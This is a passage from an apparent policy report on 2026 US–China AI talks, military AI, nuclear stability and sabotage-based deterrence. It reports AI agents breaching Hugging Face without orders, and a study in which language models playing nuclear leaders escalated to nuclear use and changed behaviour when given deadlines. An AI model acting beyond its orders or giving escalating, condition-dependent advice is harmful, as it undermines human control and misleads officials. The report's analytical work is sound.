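| Chan | An incident that causes serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital | Probably not |

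A low threshold would produce more warnings and give both governments practice in using the channel. It would also reveal more about each country's laboratories, including what their models can do and where their security is weak. A high threshold would protect those secrets, but the two governments might then first use the channel during a disaster.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, because a government that has caused one may want to explain that it meant no harm, while a government that has launched a cyberattack will usually want to hide it. Sisson also told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

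Both governments would also need to learn of incidents before they could report them. Triolo says each would first have to require its major AI companies to disclose serious incidents, then agree on a threshold with the other government, and probably assign technical staff to the work. The channel therefore depends partly on domestic regulation, which the Trump administration has resisted.

The Chinese negotiators proposed firmer rules for the channel that would set deadlines for notification, define what information to share, and specify what happens when one side fails to report an incident. They also wanted to bring more countries into the discussion of AI governance. Deadlines and consequences would make the channel more reliable but also bring it closer to the kind of international control that Kratsios rejects.

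World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* noted in early October that Washington had not published an agenda for the next session. Bessent's speech in November set out part of one and overlapped with the Chinese proposals on incidents. He put more emphasis on testing models before release, which the Chinese negotiators had not listed. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, likewise proposed that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

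Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still thought the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure. For that, each government has to believe that the other will pick up the phone and answer honestly, but neither has to accept limits on its AI.

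### Shenzhen, November 19

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reported that the two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for US–China relations. The Chinese government did not mention any limit on military systems.

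Bessent described the understanding on military decisions in a CNBC interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, though elsewhere in the interview he spoke only of "major" military operations. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

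Bessent accompanied Trump to the meeting, so he was in a good position to know what the presidents had said. He also had a reason to emphasize its importance, because the administration had said in advance that it would not announce a tariff-cut deal in Shenzhen. He presented the military understanding as one of the trip's major achievements.

Bessent may have described an explicit agreement accurately, or he may have made Xi's general remark about human control more specific than it was. Xi had made a similar remark in Washington in September, when neither government reported an agreement on military decisions. The nuclear agreement in Lima has better support because both governments published the same sentence. For Shenzhen, there is no Chinese text to compare with Bessent's words. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government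 has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump gave little sign of wanting new limits. At the Shenzhen summit, he called superintelligence "almost completely good", conceded it had "some bad elements", and opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Both governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue in November. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* gives the Chinese commerce ministry's deadline as the end of the month. It is unclear whether that session took place.

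The governments may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the session. The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's November date that way, and Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. But five days after the summit, Caixin still described the next dialogue as due in November, in the caption to Abiri's article.

The two governments also seem to have been preparing a separate session. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, said that they had confirmed it for November 27 and had already discussed its agenda and participants several times. No other outlet appears to have reported that date, and neither government appears to have published an account of such a session by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place.

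Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trade is likely to take up much of their time, because they still have to settle the tariff cuts and decide what follows the truce, which expires on January 10, 2027, according to Sky News Arabia (2026). The same two officials lead the trade and AI talks under the same consultation mechanism, so a renewed trade war could stop the AI talks even if neither government had a complaint about AI.

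## Military issues the talks leave out

American and Chinese leaders have made three main statements about human control of AI, in Lima in 2024 and in Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. These statements cover much less of modern warfare than they seem to. Armed forces already use AI to recommend targets and guide drones, and neither government has published an agreement that sets specific limits on these uses.

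### Three versions of human control

The Lima wording below comes from both governments, and the Shenzhen wording comes from Bessent alone. The Washington wording comes from Global Times' *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), a Chinese state media account of what Xi told Trump in September.

| Statement | What humans should control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
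| Lima, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nuclear warning systems and all other weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | "AI technologies" | Which military uses it covers, if any |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Major military actions" | Smaller actions, and what "major" means |

None of the three defines human control or provides a way to verify compliance. A government could claim to comply whether an officer chose every target, an operator had a few seconds to cancel each strike, or someone merely switched the system on.

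Bessent's own statements also differ in what they would allow. Requiring human involvement in "any military decisions", taken literally, would forbid weapons that both countries are developing. But he also said, according to The Straits Times, that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". That wording would allow a machine to choose every target after a human had started the operation.

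American experts in the track two dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University have published a stricter, unofficial definition. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), "meaningful human control" has three parts:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the action is lawful.
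- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

The Chinese participants publish their own glossaries. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted that the two sides had not agreed on a common glossary, and claimed that the Americans did not use the concept of meaningful human control. The American experts do use it, but the Pentagon prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

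### Nuclear warning and command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors and networks that a state's leader depends on to detect an attack and order a nuclear strike. AI could sort radar and satellite data, flag a possible launch, rank the options for a response, or route messages around damaged equipment. The Lima sentence allows all of these uses because a human could still give the order in each case.

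In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Humans were in control throughout, but they relied on a machine for warning of an attack. A modern AI system might have caught the error by comparing several sensors, or it might have made the same error more convincing.

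In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire treated the Lima agreement as only a starting point. They considered whether better data would reduce nuclear risk or simply make escalation faster and harder to follow. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

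The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) recommends writing human oversight of nuclear decisions into American law. A law would outlast a presidential statement, and Congress could pass one without Beijing's consent. But lawmakers would have to decide whether to require human oversight of the warning data or only of the launch order.

### Systems that recommend targets

A decision-support system sifts large amounts of data and recommends an action to a commander. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems can lead to misidentified targets, more civilian harm or unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control".

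The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) describes how it generated a list of people to kill and human operators then had to approve the names. Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that an approval might take about 20 seconds and that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts checked targets independently.

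If the officers were right, Lavender would meet the literal wording of all three US–China statements, since a person approved each strike. But it would probably not meet the Brookings definition, because 20 seconds is too little time to judge whether an attack is lawful.

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) links the problem to people's tendency to let a tool do part of their thinking. War makes this tendency worse. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions belonged to humans.

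### Drones and swarms below the "major" threshold

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most armed drones do not meet this definition, because a person steers them remotely. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones that strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

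A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate among themselves while a human gives general directions. A commander might, for example, send 300 drones to destroy an island's air defenses. This would satisfy the narrowest version of Bessent's formula because a human launched the operation, but the drones may select which radars, trucks and crews to hit.

An army could also send the drones out one at a time, so that no single flight would count as a "major" action. Small strikes of this kind have added up in Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A limit that covers only major operations could therefore miss the strikes that cause most casualties.

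### Cyberattacks run by AI

AI agents can find a flaw in a computer system, break in and spread through the network faster than a person can follow. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face showed that they can do this without orders. If those agents had entered a network belonging to China's missile forces, Beijing would have had to judge quickly whether Washington had sent them.

Defensive systems create a similar danger. One country's AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

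The planned incident channel could help a government explain such an accident. But neither government has promised to keep AI agents away from the other's NC3, power grid or hospitals. It is also unclear whether Bessent's formula applies to cyber operations, because intelligence agencies carry out many of these operations and a government may not regard those as military.

### Testing military systems

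Bessent has said he wants the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Armed forces test their weapons separately, and neither government has put those tests on the agenda.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that weapons with AI targeting may be unreliable in unfamiliar settings. A system that recognizes tanks in a desert may do badly in a snow-covered town, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions that the system's designers did not expect. The paper also lists unexpected escalation and weaker human oversight among the risks.

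Older automated weapons have already failed in this way. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, doubts that autonomous weapons can tell a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or trying to surrender. Attacking a soldier who is surrendering is a war crime, so a test that measured only how often a weapon recognized soldiers would miss the most important question, which is whether it can make this distinction.

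### The missing role of the two militaries

Economic officials lead the AI dialogue. The two governments are handling military crisis communication separately, and China's foreign ministry said in September that they would sign a memorandum on it, CBS News reported. Neither government has said that the memorandum will cover AI or explained how a warning received through one channel would reach the other.

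An existing military hotline gives little reason for confidence. When the United States tracked a Chinese balloon over its territory in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote in January 2026 that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until top leaders have decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over in minutes. A useful hotline would need officers on both sides who were allowed to say they did not yet know what had happened.

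### What the two armed forces are doing

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must approve many new systems before development and again before use.

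The Pentagon is trying to get more of these weapons, faster. On September 30, 2026, five days after the Washington summit ended, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply robotic and autonomous systems across the armed forces. A four-star officer will lead it. According to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*, it will have some of the powers of a separate military service. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each existing service will set up a component command.

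The administration has also pressed Anthropic to drop restrictions that kept its Claude models out of fully autonomous weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The dispute was over the company's limits, not the Pentagon's own directive, but it suggests that officials want more freedom than some suppliers will allow.

China's defense ministry used the dispute to criticize Washington. In March 2026, its spokesperson Jiang Bin said "all relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He also warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", as quoted in TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

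China is pursuing many of the same capabilities. Its officials use the word "intelligentization" for building AI into the armed forces, and a Chinese diplomat told a summit in February 2026 that China would advance it while staying out of an arms race. Liao says the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. In purchasing notices that CSET researchers studied, PLA units asked for DeepSeek models to help control groups of drones. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

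Beijing has also used a very narrow definition of the weapons it objects to. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, China described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that kills, acts without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, strikes indiscriminately and changes its own behavior by learning. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban on weapons with all five features would hardly restrict the PLA.

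"Human control" may also mean something different in Beijing. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) surveyed Chinese official, military and academic writing and found that it prioritizes control led by the Communist Party. They also found deliberate ambiguity and real debate about ethics. Party control is mainly about who commands the armed forces, so a weapon could be under the Party's command and still choose its own targets.

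### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*. In it, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both members of the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, each proposed ways to fill some of the gaps in the talks.

Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems or strategically important infrastructure. Her rule would still allow such attacks, but a human would have to decide to launch each one, so a government under attack would have less reason to wonder whether a machine had acted alone.

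Jiang's proposals were broader. He wanted explicit red lines against any AI system that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or that attacks nuclear command systems, and protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also called for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

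Jiang and Sisson agree that the most dangerous case is an AI system that attacks nuclear command without human authority. Jiang would add common definitions and a new institution, while Sisson's rule is simpler and would be easier to adopt quickly. The weakness of Sisson's rule is that a person might authorize an AI agent in general terms and leave it to pick the targets. Jiang's definition could help fix this.

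Neither proposal directly addresses systems like Lavender or small autonomous drones. Jiang acknowledged in an earlier brief, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, that defining meaningful human control would require more research on how militaries use AI. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals.

### What each country has supported at summits and the United Nations

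These issues could also come up outside the bilateral talks. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have hosted summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the UN General Assembly votes regularly on military AI.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Supported | Supported |
| UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons, November 2023 | For | Abstained |
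| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Supported | Did not support |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Not among the opponents |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Against | Abstained |

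The American position has changed more than the Chinese one. In 2023, Washington supported a resolution that mainly asked for countries' views and a report. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that it passed by 164 votes to 5. The October 2026 resolution called for negotiations on rules, and this stronger text could explain the later American vote. But the United States was also one of only five countries to oppose the 2025 resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva, so a stronger text does not explain that vote.

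The 2025 resolution on nuclear command called for human control and oversight of the command systems themselves, including those that use AI, so it covered much of what the Lima sentence leaves out. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the vote was 118 to 9, and Russia, Britain and France joined the United States in opposing it. China may have been one of the 44 countries that abstained. The resolution also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which may have put off some nuclear powers regardless of their views on AI.

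China's record is harder to interpret. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls its position on autonomous weapons "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. By abstaining, Beijing can advocate human control without accepting a binding commitment or being blamed for blocking one.

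In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. At least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Because the parties decide by consensus, any one country can block a decision. On November 21, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the parties agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without saying whether it would be binding.

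### Why the governments avoid these issues

Verification is one obstacle to limiting autonomous weapons. A drone that needs a human to approve its targets may look identical to one that does not, and an army could remove the need for approval with a software update. To prove it was complying, a government might have to reveal the weapon's code, which would also show an enemy how to deceive the weapon.

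The difficulty of verification cannot fully explain these omissions, because nobody can check the Lima commitment either. Limits on other military uses of AI would also require the two governments to give up more. Neither had announced any plan to let a machine order a nuclear strike, but both want faster targeting and large numbers of cheap drones.

*Beijing Daily* reporter Jin Liang made a related argument about the failure at A Coruña, where only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes him as saying that Washington wanted to protect its lead, that Beijing needed room to catch up, and that each feared the other would sign and then cheat. Jin writes for a Communist Party newspaper, and his account of American motives is correspondingly harsh, but he attributes self-interest to both countries.

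Distrust on both sides adds to the problem. Sullivan thought Beijing saw American proposals for limits as a trap, and Trump said in September that China wanted to "stop our progress because we're leading".

Treating AI as a security issue also makes some harmless-looking subjects difficult to discuss. If American officials taught the PLA how to test its targeting software, they might prevent an accident, but they would also help it field better weapons, which the chip controls are meant to stop.

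### The case for a narrow agenda

Some experts think the governments are right to start small. The Diplomat recommends "baby steps", beginning with nuclear weapons, where a mistake would do the most harm. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a major global convention unlikely in the short term and wants practical dialogue instead. A scholar at Fudan University prefers minimum, verifiable guardrails to an abstract call for a total ban.

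A narrow agenda also protects the talks. Officials can discuss the risk of losing control of a civilian AI model without revealing how their weapons work. If Washington asked for limits on Chinese drones, Beijing would probably bring up export controls again, as it did in Geneva in 2024.

These arguments justify postponing limits on battlefield weapons. They are less convincing as reasons to leave "human control" undefined or to keep military officers out of the incident channel, because defining the term and including officers would not require either government to give up a weapon.

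## AI rivalry and the risk of war

The drones, cyber agents and warning systems that the talks leave out would matter most in a crisis. Analysts of strategic stability ask whether such systems, and the AI rivalry in general, make the United States or China more likely to strike first. They say this could happen if leaders had less time to decide, if AI helped one country find or disable the other's nuclear forces, or if one government feared that its rival was about to gain a decisive lead.

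So far these are mostly theories. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that armed forces have only recently begun to bring AI into nuclear systems, so no one can measure the effects yet. Horowitz worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon until 2024.

### Less time to decide

Armies adopt AI partly to act faster than their opponents. If both sides do so, a government could lose a conventional war, or its leaders, before it had time to consider a response. Horowitz explains that fear of this could lead a government to adopt riskier nuclear policies. It might plan to launch on warning of an attack, before any missile lands, or authorize local commanders in advance to launch. Either policy makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

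AI could also cause a false alarm of nuclear attack. An AI warning system learns from examples, and because there is no large record of nuclear attacks, developers would have to train it on simulated ones. Officers might then trust the system too much. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Horowitz cites, people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid had not flagged and followed its advice even when their training and other indicators contradicted it.

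A mistake of this kind may already have happened. According to a second-hand account in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, which cites an analysis in The National Interest, on September 26, 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report misidentified a Chinese ship in the Middle East and claimed that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program. American forces reportedly prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned that the information was false. Officials might not catch such an error during an attack on nuclear command systems, when, according to experts quoted in The Straits Times, a government could have only minutes to decide whether its rival was responsible.

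But AI could also give leaders more time to check a warning by recognizing a missile launch sooner. Horowitz also doubts that armed forces would give up control of their most destructive weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a similar argument about China, where only the Communist Party's leader, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch.

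Horowitz points out that autocrats also have a reason to automate, because soldiers, unlike machines, might refuse an order. Xi could keep the launch decision for himself and still automate the warning system and the transmission of his orders, but his decision would then depend on the accuracy of the automated warning.

### Finding and disabling nuclear forces

A country that can always strike back has little reason to fear a surprise attack. China keeps some of its nuclear missiles on trucks and submarines, which are hard to hit because they move. AI could weaken this protection in several steps:

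1. Drones, satellites and undersea sensors collect more data than human analysts can examine.
2. AI combines the data and picks out launchers and submarines, perhaps in close to real time.
3. Fast, accurate weapons can then destroy them.
4. Beijing, fearing this, disperses its missiles or prepares to fire them early in a crisis.
5. Washington mistakes these precautions for preparations to attack.

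Horowitz doubts that the attacker could complete the second and third steps. It would have to track every launcher at once across a large country, pass on the locations, and strike before they moved again. Underwater drones have limited power and can barely communicate. Monitoring even the narrow passages that Chinese submarines use would take a great many sensors. If a few missiles survived the strike, the attacker could lose several cities in retaliation.

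The last two steps, however, don't require the technology to work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire. It also describes the opposite danger, in which hackers secretly compromise a country's forces and its leaders enter a confrontation overconfident.

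Horowitz's main conclusion is that states are less likely to take risks with nuclear AI when they are more confident that they can strike back. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 nuclear warheads and the United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile. If Horowitz is right, China's smaller arsenal gives it more reason than the United States has to automate nuclear operations, and American progress in tracking Chinese missiles would strengthen that incentive.

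### Fear of a decisive lead

The third danger, preventive war, depends on a forecast that AI systems could improve AI research themselves. Progress might then speed up so much that a small lead became overwhelming within months, and the leading country might be able to break through its rival's defenses or neutralize its nuclear weapons. A rival that expected this might decide that fighting now was safer than waiting. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars over such fears before.

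AI also makes the balance of power hard to judge. Spies can count missiles, but an AI model's abilities are difficult to measure, even for its developer. Two rival governments could therefore each expect to win a war.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would lead to war. Rendall and colleagues write that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Espionage might also keep any lead short. In autumn 2026, the best Chinese models were only about half a year behind American ones, a gap that would be decisive only if progress became far faster. Still, Jake Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead in chips could feed such fears in Beijing.

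### The security dilemma in numbers

Governments can end up in such a contest without wanting it. In a security dilemma, one country arms to protect itself, its rival arms in response, and both are less safe than before. *Build cooperation cycles, not security spirals* (Ashford, 2021) traces the problem to uncertainty about intentions, since weapons meant for defense can look threatening to others.

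A simple game shows how much the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. In it, two governments must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for advanced AI or show restraint. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome for the government making the choice.

| Its choice | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
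| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both governments do best if both restrain. But a government that restrains alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on *p*, the probability that its rival will restrain:

- Restraint is worth 4*p* on average.
- Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2.
- Restraint is better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, which means that *p* must be greater than 2/3.

A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to show restraint will therefore race, even though it would prefer that neither side did. If an inspection or a frank conversation raised that estimate to 70%, restraint would become the better choice.

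Now suppose both governments come to believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, which raises the value of racing alone from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is always greater than the 4*p* from holding back. Each government races even if it is certain the other will not, and each ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if neither raced. Reassurance no longer helps, because neither government is racing out of fear that the other will.

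The incentive for restraint weakens before the value of racing alone reaches 5. If racing alone is worth 3.5, a government must be more than 80% confident that its rival will show restraint to prefer restraint itself. At 4, it has no reason to prefer restraint even if it is certain that its rival will show it.

The game leaves out a great deal. Governments choose repeatedly, so each can hold back on the condition that the other does too, which can sustain cooperation even when a lone lead is worth 5. They also do not fully control the companies that build AI. The two countries do not start from equal positions, and winning the race might be worth less than zero if it produced an AI nobody could control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a model in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging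 them to release immature systems sooner.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

The game also leaves out a third choice, stopping the rival by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this choice the basis of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

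Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power would be able to attack the infrastructure its rival needs for advanced AI, and this shared threat would keep either from trying to dominate the other. The threats would escalate from espionage and covert sabotage of training to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers. Hatz notes that the wider strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from rogue groups and making the United States more competitive.

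Critics question whether such threats would deter anyone. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. The main objections, and the replies available to supporters, are these:

- **A bid for dominance is hard to recognize.** A missile launch is unmistakable, but one training run looks much like another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus on a particular danger sign, AI systems that carry out AI research with little human involvement. Spies might detect that, though perhaps too late.
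- **Sabotage may only cause a delay.** The victim could repair the damage or move the work to a hidden site. Supporters can answer that a rival could attack again, and that a delay might be long enough to negotiate.
- **The threat may not be believable.** Bombing a nuclear power's data center could start the war the strategy is meant to prevent. The three recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centers far from cities. Rendall and colleagues add that governments might run the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, as Washington risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

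These replies make MAIM more plausible as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping them calm. Deterrence requires both sides to know which actions would bring an attack, and by mid-November 2026 Washington and Beijing had not even published a definition of an AI incident. The strategy would also make accidents more dangerous, because governments that expected sabotage would have reason to suspect each other whenever a data center failed.

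### Do the chip controls make war over Taiwan more likely?

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. Analysts disagree about whether the chip controls themselves add to that danger.

Critics of the controls argue that they reduce what China would lose in a war. Huawei and other Chinese companies once relied on TSMC for their best processors, so a war that stopped its factories would have hurt China as well as the United States. Washington ended much of that business. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in 2025 that this removed one of Beijing's reasons to leave the factories alone, since losing them would now hurt American AI far more than Chinese AI. He preferred to let China buy chips and focus restrictions on chipmaking machines. If Beijing also feared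 a decisive American lead, it might see destroying the factories as a way to prevent one.

Defenders of the export controls reply that chips play a small part in Beijing's thinking. China claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, and a war would harm China far more than gaining the chips would help it. China also could not expect to capture working factories, because they depend on foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals. To the extent that the controls slow China's military, they also make an invasion harder, but there is no good public evidence of how much they have slowed it.

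Beijing's behavior so far gives the critics little support. It suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan, but it did not cancel the Shenzhen summit over the remote access rule. The critics' remedy, looser American controls, might also no longer restore China's dependence on Taiwan's factories, because China is reducing that dependence by choice. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H200, a TSMC-made chip, even after Washington allowed the sales.

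### Crises played by people and by language models

Researchers cannot experiment with real nuclear crises, so they use games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

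Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a planned action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the computer replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident was told about it.

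At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and the models often went further. The table shows how often each model reached three higher levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
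| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for all-out war come from only three cases. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents pushed already extreme choices to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four games against the other models, but with one it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. A developer who tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

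Earlier studies had broadly similar results. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several older models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to the scenario's wording, and largely ignored differences between opponents.

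People misread each other too. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a simulation from the 2010s with American and Chinese participants. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure the Chinese team. This alarmed the Chinese players, who thought the carrier was now ideally placed to attack and harder to hit. This is one anecdote from an organizer, but it illustrates the security dilemma between human players.

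None of these games can show how likely a war is. The players know that nobody will die, and 21 games are too few for precise percentages. Each of Payne's games also ended with a winner, which a real nuclear war might not have. He tested models in command, while armed forces are more likely to use them as advisers. The results are more useful as a warning about their use as advisers, since a model whose recommendations change with a deadline or the wording of a question could mislead an official who has little time to check them.

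### What a channel for AI incidents could achieve

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) proposes judging the planned US–China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, by whether they reduce secrecy and help the two governments communicate. She argues that they are not arms control, because they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

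The Cold War offers some evidence about such measures. The United States proposed a direct line to Moscow on December 12, 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet government accepted the following April, according to the Stanley Center (2020). Before the line existed, Soviet diplomats in Washington gave urgent telegrams to a messenger and hoped he would not stop on the way to the Western Union office. Christian Ruhl writes that leaders later used the line to try to calm crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967.

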